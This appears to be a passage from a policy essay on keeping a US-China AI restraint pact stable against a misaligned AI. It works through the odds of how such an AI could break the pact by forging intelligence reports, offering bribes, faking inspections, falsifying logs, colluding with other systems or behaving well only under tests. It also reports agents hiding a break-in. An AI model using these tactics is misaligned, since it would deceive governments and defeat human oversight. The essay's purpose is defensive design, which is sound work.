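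Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. If b is the chance that the other state is already racing, holding back is worth 4(1 − b) and racing is worth 3(1 − b) + b. Holding back is better as long as b is below 50 percent. One report would leave b below that level, so it would not end the agreement. A second report of the same quality, from a separate source, would raise b to 69 percent, and the state would race. An AI could therefore break the agreement with two forged reports that seemed to come from separate sources, if the state did not suspect forgery.

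If the state thinks that being left behind would be a catastrophe, worth −6 instead of 0, it will race as soon as b passes 12.5 percent, and b was already almost that high before any report arrived. A pact can make such a state more patient by reducing what it loses while inspectors work. For example, the state could keep its chips in a monitored facility, where it could restart training within days if the other side turned out to be cheating.

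Inspections are less useful against a bribe. Suppose an AI promises to help one state, so that racing alone becomes worth 6 to it. That state then does better by racing whatever its rival does, and a clean inspection of the rival gives it no reason to hold back. Katzke and Futerman argue that the winner of the race might lose control of what it built, which suggests that the state should doubt the promise. The AI would have to persuade the state's leaders otherwise, so a warning could help, as it might have in Mexico.

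An accused state might also refuse an inspection to protect its secrets. Iraq obstructed United Nations inspectors in the 1990s, which many governments took as a sign that it still had banned weapons. After invading in 2003, the United States found no stockpiles. If innocent states often refuse, a refusal is weak evidence of guilt. The pact could make refusals rarer, and therefore stronger evidence, by limiting what inspectors may look at and treating any refusal as a breach.

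### When the channel and the inspectors depend on AI

All this assumes that the inspection can be trusted. But officials may use AI to translate messages on the channel, search satellite images and read data centre records. A misaligned AI in any of these jobs could invent a breach or hide one. If it could fake an inspection as easily as a report, a positive finding would also leave the estimate at 10 percent. VOA cites a Reuters report that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

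One reply is to keep AI out of the few steps that matter most. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teleprinter link, and each government used its embassy to deliver the tapes for encoding its messages. A modern channel could similarly rely on couriers to carry encryption keys by hand and on interpreters who know their counterparts. Inspectors can count chips and read electricity meters themselves. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have physical access to the chips, but later want to rely more on tamper-resistant devices built into the chips, with fewer visits. If AI systems help to design or read those devices, deception might be easier under the later arrangement than under the first.

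Each state could also use separate AI systems, from different developers, to check the same evidence. The proposal already encourages the United States and China to verify compliance independently. Using separate systems works well against ordinary errors, since two systems are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. Their agreement adds little, however, if both learned from similar data or have reasons to cooperate with each other.

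The states could also test the system, for instance by secretly moving a few chips to an undeclared building and seeing whether the other side's inspectors find them. They would have to agree on such tests in advance, because a test could otherwise look like a breach. Regular tests would reveal a system that often fails, but an AI that recognised the tests could behave well until a real dispute.

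Checks by people are slow, and a government that fears an opponent's AI may not feel able to wait for them. The two states could agree that after a serious accusation, the accused would stop training at the suspected site and the accuser would stop at a comparable site of its own until inspectors had reported. The accuser would then lose less by waiting, and a frivolous accusation would interrupt its own training too. An AI could abuse the rule by forging one accusation after another, so the states might limit each pause to a fixed number of days and require new physical evidence for another.
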